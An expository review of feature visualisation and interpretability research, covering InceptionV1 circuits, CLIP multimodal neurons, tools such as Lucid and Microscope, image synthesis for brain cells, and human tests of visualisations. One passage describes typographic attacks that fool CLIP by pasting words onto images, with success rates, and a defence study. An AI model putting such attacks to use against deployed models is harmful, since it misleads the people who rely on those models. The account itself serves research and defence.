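Simple drawings of curves raised the activation to up to 24 standard deviations above average, and changing their colour or brightness made little difference. Angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. Neuroscientists use the same approach, and *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* had already tested single artificial units with 362 shapes from earlier brain research. One weakness the drawings revealed was that barely visible changes to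 a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

As the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. Together, the neurons in the family respond to nearly every orientation.

The other three kinds of evidence come from the weights. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. The positive weights from a simple detector with the same orientation form the shape of the curve, while the weights along the curve are negative for a detector with the opposite orientation. Suppose three positions on the curve have weights of 1 for the matching detector and −1 for the opposite one. A matching curve that produces an activation of 2 at each position adds 6. A reversed curve that produces the same activations in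 the opposite detector subtracts 6, and the network sets the negative total to zero.

Neurons in later layers that detect circles and spirals use the curve detectors as one would expect. The researchers also set all the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of the algorithm. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the hand-set neurons approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

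Image priors don't affect the weights, so evidence from the weights avoids the main weakness of synthesised images. But researchers can interpret a weight only if they know the function of the neurons at both ends, and they largely identify those functions from synthesised images and dataset examples.

A second circuit suggests that classifiers can learn how the parts of an object are arranged, which the scrambled early pictures had left unclear. Over several layers, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. One pair of units detects a head joined to a neck, and its weights favour a head only on the correct side. Olah and colleagues had not yet confirmed their account of the circuit by editing its weights.

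### Several features in one neuron

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Olah and colleagues call them *polysemantic*. For example, the InceptionV1 neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that it was not simply detecting something the three have in common, such as round shiny shapes that could be either eyes or headlights. The synthesised images contained whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts, and a response to round shiny shapes would not explain these details.

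Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between features.

Olah and colleagues found a clue to the cause in how InceptionV1 handles cars. One layer has a neuron that detects cars from the pattern of windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the first neuron's output goes to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixing is not just a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and suggest that it lets a layer store more features than it has neurons.

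For example, suppose neuron $a$ responds to one breed of dog, neuron $b$ responds to another, and both respond to cars. A later neuron can detect cars from $a + b - 1$, which is positive only when both are active, and another can detect the first breed from $a - b$. The two neurons then represent three features. This scheme suits features that rarely occur together, because the car detector also activates when both breeds are present.

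The weights show that InceptionV1 spreads the car feature across dog neurons, but not that saving space is the reason. A 2026 rereading of the cat and car evidence disputes the original interpretation.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) applied these methods to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match internet images with their captions. Some of its neurons respond to a subject in almost any form. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one that responds to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man.

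Ordinary searches rarely separate such facets, so Goh and colleagues developed *faceted feature visualisation*, in which the researcher chooses a theme, such as faces or text. They first train a linear probe, a simple classifier that weights and adds a layer's activations, to tell images of that theme from ordinary photographs. The search then maximises

$$f(g(x)) + w^T\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big).$$

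Here $g(x)$ is the list of activations in a lower layer, $f$ computes the chosen neuron's activation from them, $w$ holds the probe's weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists item by item. The expression in brackets is the attribution from *Building Blocks*, kept separate for each lower-layer unit.

Suppose two lower-layer units are typical of faces, one for skin and one for upturned mouths, and the probe gives each a weight of 1. A neuron for happiness has a gradient of 2 with respect to the mouth unit and 0 with respect to the skin unit. Adding $w^T g(x)$ to the objective would reward skin and mouths equally. With the gradient included, increasing the mouth unit's activation by 1 adds 2 to the second term, while increasing the skin unit's activation adds nothing. Goh and colleagues found that including the gradient produced far better images.

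The researcher chooses the theme of these pictures, so a face is not evidence that the neuron responds to faces. The expression on the face is more informative, because the same theme produced smiles for one neuron and crying for another. The researchers sometimes learned new facts from ordinary searches. For a neuron associated with South Africa, the search produced the word "Imbewu", which turned out to be the name of a South African television drama.

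Strong activations can still be misleading about a neuron's usual role. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for a neuron associated with East Africa. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and similar symbols, but the much more common medium activations seemed to reflect mostly people's ethnicity. A picture that maximises the activation would tend not to show this.

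CLIP's response to written words also makes it easy to fool. Goh and colleagues pasted a word eight times onto each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and checked whether the model's top answer changed to the intended class. The most effective words succeeded in 97% of cases while changing about 7% of the pixels. "Trash" produced "waste container" 95.4% of the time, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time, and three dollar signs produced "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too.

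The researchers found these three attacks by looking for neurons that were sensitive to text, but found others, including "pizza" and "iPod", by trying the names of ImageNet classes. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had proposed such attacks after the team discovered that the model was using text to classify images. The result confirms that CLIP relies on written words. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) later used linear probes to look for the layers and components responsible, to help defend against such attacks.

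### Objections and replies

All this research except the CLIP study focused on InceptionV1, which the Google researchers had chosen for *Building Blocks* because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. They did not know why, so their findings might not apply to other networks. Olah and colleagues did report curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in networks trained to recognise places, but they called this evidence "anecdotal", and it covered only a couple of simple features. They also warned that two neurons can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as fur and a whole dog.

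The choice of examples raises a similar doubt, because curves are an easy case that researchers would expect to find. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* addresses this by describing fifteen InceptionV1 neurons that nobody had predicted, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth pattern on the other. They may help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Goh and colleagues provided a better check by classifying a sample of 50 CLIP neurons: 76% seemed interpretable, 18% were polysemantic with recognisable facets, and 6% remained unexplained. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. Individual neurons also don't account for everything a network can recognise. OpenAI staff noticed that CLIP often recognised photographs of San Francisco, but they could not find a neuron for the city or a clear combination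 of neurons that represented it.

Studying ten curve neurons in detail took months, so doing the same for a whole network seems impractical. Cammarata and colleagues replied that people can usually identify a neuron's main function by glancing at its synthesised images and dataset examples. Anyone can view these in OpenAI Microscope, an online catalogue. But this method relies on the viewer's judgement, and the detailed experiments were valuable because they did not rely on it alone.

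Olah and colleagues also answered the complaint that such research is too qualitative to be scientific by pointing out that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result too. This defends looking at pictures as a way to find things, but it gives no way to tell a correct interpretation from an appealing one. They also replied that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. An experiment can test that prediction and show that an interpretation is wrong.

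## 2015–2026: the researchers, the journal and the software

A researcher needs the same network, pictures of its units and working code to test someone else's interpretation of a unit. Between 2015 and 2021, Olah's small group provided much of this, and some of its members also edited the journal that published most of the group's results.

### DeepDream's public following

One of DeepDream's pictures, a scene full of squirrels, slugs, dogs and eyes, circulated before Google had explained its origin. In June 2015 Reddit users argued about whether a person or a computer had made it, as Vice's *Was This Psychedelic Image Made by Man or Machine* reported. Google described the method on 18 June, and on 1 July Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*, released the code as a notebook, a document that combines text with code the reader can run. Users supplied a photograph and chose which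 layer to exaggerate, how many steps to run and how far to zoom, and they could also use a different trained network.

The notebook depended on Caffe, a deep-learning library that was hard to install. The artist Mario Klingemann told Artnome (2018) that setting it up was "a very painful hurdle". Within a week of the release, PyImageSearch's *bat-country* (2015) offered an easier package that could make a DeepDream image in three lines of code. It also pointed readers to a more powerful command-line tool by Justin Johnson and a ready-made Caffe installation by Tomasz Malisiewicz.

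Tyka (2016), in *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, lists Memo Akten, Gene Kogan, Kyle McDonald and several other artists who started experimenting with the code immediately. In February 2016 the Gray Area Foundation in San Francisco held an exhibition and auction with Google. Brueck (2016) counted 29 works. The most expensive, Akten's *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (2015), sold for $8,000. It started from a satellite view of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency. The auction raised $97,600 for the foundation.

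The artists wanted striking pictures and did not need to know whether they described the network faithfully. Some also wanted more variety, because the released network filled photographs with dog-like creatures that users called "puppy slugs". Klingemann tried to avoid these by training his own models. In *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), Kogan kept the network but exaggerated other layers, and found rarer content such as bowls shaped like chalices.

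Yosinski and colleagues released the Deep Visualization Toolbox for researchers in the same summer, with their paper on blurring and clipping. It runs a trained network on live webcam video and displays each layer's activations as they change. For a selected unit, it also shows synthesised images and dataset examples. A user who thinks a unit detects faces can move in and out of view and watch whether its activation rises and falls.

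### Distill, an interactive journal

Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, launched *Distill* in March 2017 and were its founding editors. Writing in *Distill*, Carter and Olah (2017) describe it as an independent organisation set up in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research and others. Nielsen (2017), a member of its steering committee, explains in a launch post there that the main idea was to let readers change a model inside the article, try out a hypothesis and see the result at once, which a printed page or PDF does not allow.

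The web format suited feature visualisation particularly well. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows every channel's picture, so readers can check whether the examples in the main text are unusually clear. Several articles also had notebooks that reproduced their diagrams in the browser. By August 2018 more than 6,000 readers, about 3% of those who had viewed these articles, had opened a notebook (Distill, 2018). These readers could start a new experiment within minutes without installing anything.

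Distill reviewed articles on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Reviewers posted their comments in the article's repository, which the journal made public when it published the article. Readers could then raise further problems, and the journal could display a serious one in the article's margin if the author did not deal with it. Distill asked reviewers to judge whether an article advanced the field's discussion, how well it communicated, and whether its broad claims matched its results.

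The editors wrote many of the journal's articles, and Olah or Carter co-wrote most of those that established the standard methods of feature visualisation. Editors could not take part in reviewing their own papers. At first they found an independent editor through the steering committee, and from 2018 they appointed a temporary "acting editor" from the research community. Anyone can still read the reviews of the published articles, which is a better safeguard than most journals offer.

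The journal stayed small, with 12 papers by August 2018. Its editors were volunteers, and because few researchers also had design skills, they spent 20 to 80 hours helping with each article. They dropped this mentoring from the official policy in 2018, but articles still took a lot of work. *Distill* told prospective authors that an article often takes more than 100 hours. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), advice from a *Distill* author, recommends allowing about twice as long for both writing and review as for a conference paper.

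In July 2021 the editors stopped accepting submissions. Their statement, Distill (2021), gives several reasons:

- They had founded the journal so that authors of interactive articles would get academic credit, and no longer believed that it had this effect. Open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones did not change their minds.
- The main obstacle for authors was the effort and the rare mix of skills required, not the lack of a journal.
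- Editors had to support authors closely and then decide whether to reject them.
- Publishing the editors' own articles looked corrupt to some critics, so the journal had turned down several that the editors considered valuable.
- Several volunteers had burned out, and reviews had become slow.

The editors recommended that most authors publish on their own websites, using *Distill*'s free template. They first announced a one-year break, but the journal is now on an "indefinite hiatus", according to its website. The articles are still online.

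### Lucid and Lucent

Olah's group released Lucid in March 2018, and Google announced it together with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. A Lucid tutorial calls it "a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream". The DeepDream notebook contained one method, whereas Lucid has separate components for the objective, the parameterisation and the random transformations, so a researcher can change one and keep the rest. It came with ready-to-use networks and with notebooks for Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser.

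Lucid uses TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, but many researchers preferred PyTorch. In May 2020 Lim Swee Kiat, who had no affiliation with the original team, released a PyTorch version called Lucent. Tom Lieberum later wrote documentation and developed it further, according to Lucent's site. Lucent can visualise an InceptionV1 channel in a few lines of code. Researchers were still using it in 2024, when *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied it to features from sparse autoencoders.

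By December 2026 most of this software had aged badly:

- **DeepDream.** Google made the original repository, Google's *deepdream*, read-only in December 2023. The notebook is still there to read, but running it requires Caffe. The easier option is TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a tutorial with a minimal version that runs in Colab.
- **Lucid.** The repository has had no changes since February 2023, and its owners have archived it, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. *Luna*, a later package inspired by Lucid, notes that Lucid does not support TensorFlow 2. Colab now supplies that version, so Lucid's notebooks no longer run at the click of a button.
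- **Lucent.** The newest packaged release that piwheels' *torch-lucent* lists dates from May 2021. By late 2024 a programmer who had made a modified copy of *Lucent* reported that the original no longer worked with Colab's default libraries. Ecosyste.ms records a later change to the original code, in March 2025, but the standard installation command fetches the packaged release. New users will probably have to resolve version conflicts themselves.

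The loss is smaller than it sounds because the basic method takes little code. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a newcomer's project from 2021, did not use Lucid and ran in about a minute on a laptop. Its picture of one unit in VGG19 differed from the one in OpenAI's catalogue, but its author judged that both clearly showed the same feature. Jensen (2026), in *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, built a new program for DINOv3, a recent vision model that learns without labels. Jensen warns that the synthesised pictures tend to be too saturated and to duplicate objects, and thinks the generation method causes much of this.

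### Microscope and the circuits collaboration

In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a catalogue of visualisations of every significant layer and neuron in eight or nine vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers). Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Carter did most of the work. Lucid could already make the same pictures, but visualising a whole network could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. The catalogue cut the time needed to look up a neuron from minutes to seconds. According to OpenAI's *Microscope*, this speed helped the team find unexpected features such as the high-low frequency detectors.

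Every neuron also had its own web address. If someone claims that an InceptionV1 neuron detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector, a sceptic can inspect all three neurons online. The address also identifies which version of InceptionV1 the claim is about. Several versions were in use, which caused confusion.

OpenAI's announcement is still online, with links to individual neurons. Two independent sites from 2026 offer something similar for InceptionV1. Youngjin Shin's playground, also called *Feature Visualization*, covers more than 1,500 units. The other site, whose first page is *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, pairs each neuron's synthesised image with the ten ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most strongly. It describes the synthesised image as "a visual hypothesis" about what the neuron responds to.

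Microscope was partly meant to support the circuits research, which *Distill* published as a "thread" of short articles and expert commentary. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, and the organisers thought that a group could study them all one by one. They planned the work in an open Slack channel and offered small projects to newcomers who asked. Outsiders could also propose articles there. According to *Distill*, the thread's previous authors decided which to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements.

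Few outsiders wrote for the thread, which published nine articles. The thread's citation lists nine people, six of whom had also built Microscope. Lim, who had written Lucent on his own initiative, is one of the other three. Joining was easy, but few people outside a research laboratory could spare the months that a study like *Curve Detectors* took.

### Where the work went next

Olah left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Carter later joined him there. Their team moved from image classifiers to language models. It publishes on its own website, much as *Distill*'s editors had recommended, in a series called the Transformer Circuits Thread. Synthesised images have little role in this work because the models take in text. To interpret a feature, the team mostly reads the passages that activate it, which are the textual equivalent of dataset examples.

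Nick Cammarata stayed at OpenAI for a time, where he started a project to explain language-model neurons automatically, and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he returned to InceptionV1 and argued that he and Olah had misread the network's best-known circuit. He uses pictures of neurons as a starting point for studying the network's own mechanisms. Goodfire's *Painting with Concepts* describes an application that lets users create pictures with features found inside an image generator. These pictures are the product rather than a means of explaining the model.

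Other groups studied whether the images work as explanations. Researchers at the University of Tübingen and the neighbouring Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems measure whether the images help people predict what a unit will respond to. Their experiments have compared synthesised images with photographs and covered nine networks. They argue that making a network larger does not by itself make it easier to interpret, and that developers would have to train for interpretability.

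In Berlin, Kirill Bykov, Marina Höhne and colleagues treat the images as evidence that someone might use to audit a network. They therefore focus on how reliable the images are, including whether a developer could alter a network so that its images hide what a unit does.

Two groups have concentrated on improving the pictures. Thomas Fel and colleagues, at Brown University and in Toulouse, want to explain the large networks now in use, where the 2017 method works poorly. They treat a synthesised image as one part of an explanation and mark which areas of it matter most to the network. *VITAL* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, steers the search towards activations with statistics like those of real photographs, to make pictures that people can understand more easily.

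Neuroscientists use the images as stimuli. They synthesise a picture that should excite a particular brain cell, show it to an animal and record the cell's response, which tests the prediction directly. The code published with one neuroscience dataset includes a copy of the visualisation software Lucent.

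## 2018–2026: synthesising preferred images for brain cells

Activation maximisation usually uses gradients, but neuroscientists can't obtain them directly from a brain. An electrode measures only a neuron's firing rate, the number of electrical pulses, or spikes, it produces per second. Some neuroscientists therefore use a search that needs no gradients and score each image by the neuron's response. Others train a network to predict the neuron's responses, optimise images on that network, and then show them to the animal.

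### Evolving images during a recording

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched over the codes of the generator used in DGN-AM. They recorded from six macaques, in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to things like faces or bodies. Each experiment began with 40 codes for random grey textures. The program then repeatedly

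1. showed the monkey the 40 images, each for a tenth of a second;
2. ranked the codes by how many spikes their images produced;
3. kept the ten best codes unchanged;
4. made 30 new codes by recombining successful ones and changing some of their numbers at random.

A session ran for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours. Ponce and colleagues first tried the method on CaffeNet, where most of the evolved images activated their target unit more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs did.

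In the monkeys, the response to the evolved images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The average rise was 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. Responses to a fixed set of reference pictures, mixed in throughout, stayed level or fell slightly, so the neurons had not just become more active in general. The best evolved image and the best reference picture differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image drew the stronger response in 24 of them. This comparison is weaker than the one on CaffeNet, because a monkey can view only a limited number of photographs. For the sites that Ponce and colleagues illustrate, the reference set had 108 or 2,550 pictures.

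One neuron responded best to photographs of monkeys' faces and torsos. Image searches run for it on different days all produced a brown object topped by a smaller, rounder patch with dark spots. At another site, photographs of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown drew slightly stronger responses than the evolved images, which looked a little like the worker. Other evolved images did not resemble any recognisable object.

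Ponce and colleagues ran two checks on how much of this came from the neurons and how much from the generator. In three monkeys, they used AlexNet to find photographs that were similar, moderately similar or dissimilar to an evolved image, and recorded the same neuron's responses to them. The similar photographs produced the strongest responses. They also recorded from a seventh monkey's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, where researchers can independently measure a neuron's preferred edge angle by showing the animal stripes. The angles in the evolved images had a correlation of 0.59 with those measurements, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the data.

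### Optimising images on a model of the cells

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo set out two goals in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018). The simpler was to "stretch" a recording site, or drive it beyond the highest rate that natural images produce. The harder was to set the activity of a whole population of sites at once. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), they worked with monkeys and targeted V4, an intermediate stage between V1 and IT. Their images pushed the targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They also gained a good deal of independent control over the population, which they describe as "not yet perfect".

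Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, did the equivalent in mouse V1. They showed mice images for half a second each and measured the neurons' activity from changes in fluorescence. They trained a network with three convolutional layers to predict the responses. All the neurons shared these layers, and each had its own weighted sum of the layers' output. They used this network to optimise an image for each neuron, then showed the images to the same mouse. According to the preprint, *Inception in visual cortex*, the images drove their target cells significantly better than the best stimuli from linear models, which treat a response as a weighted sum of pixels.

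Some of the preferred images were checkerboards or sharp corners (Medical Xpress, 2019), although textbooks describe V1 neurons as edge detectors. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later used the same loop, with 5,100 photographs and thousands of neurons, to study which changes to an image don't affect a V1 neuron's response.

These experiments are a harder test than most visualisations of artificial networks have to pass. When a program optimises an image for a unit in InceptionV1, it reads the activation from the same network it searched, so the activation is bound to be high and only a viewer's interpretation can be wrong. A model of a neuron, however, is an approximation fitted to a limited number of recordings. It predicts that a new and often strange image will excite the cell, and recording the cell's response can show that it does not.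 The evolutionary method makes no such prediction during the search, because it measures the cell's response to every image. The prediction comes afterwards, when researchers use the evolved image to pick out new photographs that should excite the cell.

A strong response still confirms only that the image excites the cell, not which aspect of it matters. That aspect can be one a viewer barely notices. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), researchers used a model to alter photographs so slightly that the changes were nearly invisible. In recordings from IT cortex in three animals, the altered photographs shifted the joint activity of ten sites several times further in the chosen direction than in other directions.

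Researchers can also invert a fitted model. In *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity*, Bauer, Margrie and Clopath (2026) adjusted a ten-second film until their model's predicted activity matched the recorded activity. The reconstructions had a pixel-by-pixel correlation of 0.57 with the films the mice had watched, compared with 0.24 for earlier reconstructions of still images from V1. Bauer and colleagues found that the number of recorded neurons and averaging over several models mattered most for reconstruction quality.

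### The same neuron with two generators

If a generator supplies part of every picture, two generators should give different pictures of the same neuron. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested this in the brain. They ran two evolutionary searches for each recording site and interleaved the images, so that both searches tested the same neuron in the same state. One search used the 2019 generator, which tends to produce textures without whole objects. The other used BigGAN, a later generator that produces realistic objects and can't easily produce anything else.

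They analysed 154 of these paired searches in two macaques. A search succeeded if the firing rate rose significantly above its starting level:

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The measure puts BigGAN at a slight disadvantage because its first images already produced stronger responses, leaving less room to improve. But the final firing rates are consistent with the measure. They were higher for textures in V1 and V4, and about equal in posterior IT.

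For one site in posterior IT, the texture search produced a curved brown surface and the BigGAN search produced a bird-like creature on grass. The neuron fired about equally for both. A curved edge like the one along the bird's neck may have been enough to make it fire, but someone who saw only the BigGAN image might well have called it a bird neuron. Wang told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that a label such as "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap".

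Wang and Ponce think that most of these neurons respond to local features that both generators can produce, not to several unrelated things. To test this, they estimated which regions of each image best accounted for the firing. The resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.13 between the two searches at the same site, and almost zero between different sites. The images were also slightly more alike within a site than between sites (0.414 against 0.397 on their measure of similarity). So the shared features seem real, but the effect is small enough that some of the neurons could still be polysemantic.

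In the artificial networks that Wang and Ponce tested, by contrast, the texture generator produced the higher activations in every layer, even the last one, which classifies objects. In posterior IT, texture images produced more firing from 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and object images produced more from 110 milliseconds on. Each unit in an ordinary image classifier gives only one activation per image, so it has no comparable change over time.

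The study does not show which property of the generators matters, because they differ in design and training as well as in the images they produce. One generator's code has 4,096 numbers and the other's has 256. Wang and Ponce argue that if the texture generator were simply easier to steer, it should have performed better everywhere.

They also checked whether the searches had reached a peak, by moving away from the final BigGAN image in 10 to 20 directions and measuring the neuron's response along each. After searches that had raised firing strongly, 52% of the response curves with a significant effect were bell-shaped and 12% kept rising or falling. After weaker searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. Many of the weaker searches therefore probably stopped before reaching a peak, so their final images are a poor guide to what excites the neuron most.

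### Models that predict well and control badly

The model-based method depends on the quality of the model, which researchers usually judge by how well it predicts neural responses to new photographs. Hundreds of networks now predict these responses about equally well. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a stricter test. Researchers use each model to synthesise images that should set a neuron's firing to 11 chosen levels, some far outside the range that photographs produce.

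Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, give figures for two models, measured in the face-responsive IT cortex of two macaques. Both models used the network ResNet-50. One copy had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial examples. Prince and colleagues fitted each to a monkey's responses to 800 photographs, and at many sites the two predicted new responses almost identically. They then took the five most reliable sites in each monkey. For each site, both models altered ten photographs to produce the 11 levels, and the monkey saw the results the next day. The table gives the average correlation between intended and measured firing:

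| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Second monkey | 0.308 | 0.711 |

They also made images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' actual responses. Judged by eye, its images emphasised the outlines of faces, while the other model's emphasised textures such as hair and fur.

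That experiment covered only ten sites and two networks, but a larger one supports the same conclusion. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes recordings from five macaques, in V4, IT and the earlier area V3, with models built on ten networks. All the models except the one built on AlexNet predicted responses to photographs about equally well. Those built on adversarially trained networks, including a vision transformer, consistently controlled the neurons as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites.

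Wang, Prince and colleagues (*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, 2026) explain how a model can predict well and still fail at control. Suppose images have two features, a coarse shape that varies by about 10 across photographs and a fine texture that varies by about 0.1. The neuron responds only to the shape, with a weight of 1, but the fitted model also gives the texture a weight of 5. On photographs, this error changes the prediction by only about 0.5, which is small compared with a response that varies by about 10.

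Gradient ascent exposes the mistake because it changes each feature in proportion to its weight. A step that adds 1 to the shape adds 5 to the texture. The model predicts a rise of 1 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 26, but the neuron's response rises by only 1. The same model would correctly predict the response to an image from a better model that changed only the shape. This fits another of the group's findings, that some models whose own images fail to drive neurons can still predict which of the other models' images will succeed.

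Fine detail varies little across photographs, so recordings made with photographs hardly constrain the model's weights on it. The account also suggests that this is why high-frequency patterns appear in such images.

### Results from a model alone

Several recent studies optimise images on a model of the human brain without testing them on people. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used Meta's TRIBE v2, which predicts fMRI activity, a measure of blood oxygen, at about 20,000 points on the cortex. They ran five searches for each of seven regions, producing 35 images. Each search maximised the predicted activity in the target region minus the average everywhere else, because maximising the target alone tended to raise predicted activity in many regions together.

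The patterns grew larger and more organised from V1 to V4. Images for a face-responsive region contained eyes, noses and jaws, and those for a motion-responsive region had streaks like a long-exposure photograph. Images for a place-responsive region contained only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to interpret. They used no generator that could have supplied the facial features. They did impose a prior by building the greyscale images from a limited range of coarse Fourier waves, but it was the same for all seven regions and cannot explain the differences between them.

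Two details complicate the results. Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face-region images with the clearest face they had produced, and the model predicted that the images for V2 and V3 would each excite a neighbouring area more than their target.

The best image synthesised for the face region had a predicted activity of +0.339, about four times the +0.080 for a photograph of a face. A line drawing of a face scored +0.039 and random noise −0.020. The comparison used a single photograph, and nobody's brain activity was measured. The gap could mean that the image would excite the region unusually strongly, or that the search had found a flaw in the model. Bladon and Bent favour the second reading and call such images "adversarial super-stimuli". *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), another study confined to models, supports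 their caution by showing that an imperceptible change to an image could sharply alter a standard model's prediction for the same face region.

*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Vis-Lens, which uses a diffusion model to generate realistic images intended to raise or lower activity in a chosen brain region. Zhao and colleagues trained it on fMRI data from people looking at photographs, and used a separate model to predict the effect of the new images. They compared it with BrainACTIV, an earlier method that tries to lower activity by reversing the change that raises it. Vis-Lens produced the larger predicted decrease in all seven regions in their main comparison, and in four of them BrainACTIV's images raised the predicted activity instead. For increases, each method had the larger predicted effect in three regions, and they tied in the seventh. Zhao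 and colleagues call the study "entirely in-silico" and propose showing the images to people next.

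## 2020–2024: testing whether the images help people

An image synthesised for an artificial unit is bound to activate it, but people who see the image may still misjudge how the unit responds to other images. Before 2020, researchers judged this mostly by their own impressions. A group at the University of Tübingen then began to measure what people learn from synthesised images, and a group led from MIT later tested whether the images help people find faults in a network.

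### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested the standard method from *Feature Visualization*. In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated an InceptionV1 channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one that activated it more. In two of the three conditions, the participant also saw nine reference images showing what activates the channel most and nine showing what activates it least. The references were synthesised images in one of these conditions and other photographs in the other. The third condition had no references.

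Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part, and the experiment covered 45 channels. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With synthesised references, they chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials (the margin is two standard errors), so the images do give people some information about a channel. With photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, they chose correctly in 92 ± 2% of trials. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster.

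Lucky guesses make the difference look smaller than it is. Someone who knows the answer in a fraction $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest will score

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}.$$

On this simple model, 82% corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of trials, and 92% to knowing it in 84%.

A second experiment, with 23 people and different channels, varied the number of references. Publications often show a single picture per unit, so one condition gave participants just one strongly activating image. They scored 65 ± 5% with a synthesised image and 73 ± 4% with a photograph. Another condition repeated the full set of 18 references. Zimmermann and colleagues later ran the same task online with crowd workers, people paid for short tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, as a check before their 2021 study. The three runs with 18 references gave these results:

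| Experiment | Participants | Synthesised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the laboratory | 10 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, in the laboratory | 23 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Online repeat | 260 | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

The paper's abstract reports 82%, the most favourable of the three figures for synthesised images. Photographs led by 10 points in the first experiment and by 19 in the other two. The crowd workers prepared with only one worked example and two practice trials, but so did those who saw photographs.

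Experience does not seem to explain the results either, since in the second experiment the ten people familiar with such networks did as well as the thirteen who were not. Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published pictures are unusually clear by comparing random channels with nine hand-picked ones, most of which Olah and colleagues had selected as interpretable. The difference was small and not significant, but with nine channels and ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

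The task may favour photographs, because the images people have to judge are photographs too. For example, the photographs that most activate a snout channel might all show dogs on grass. A participant could then match one dog on grass with another and be right without knowing whether the channel responds to the snout, the dog or the grass. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how units behave on natural images, and that their task measures this directly.

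That is a fair defence of the task, but *Feature Visualization* had recommended synthesised images largely to separate the cause of a response from whatever usually accompanies it. The experiment could not detect this advantage, because strongly activating photographs tend to contain both the cause and what accompanies it. It also tested only one recipe and the two extremes of each channel's activation. Olah answered technical questions while the group was preparing the study, but he and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply to the results. Their 2017 article had already suggested looking at synthesised images and dataset examples together.

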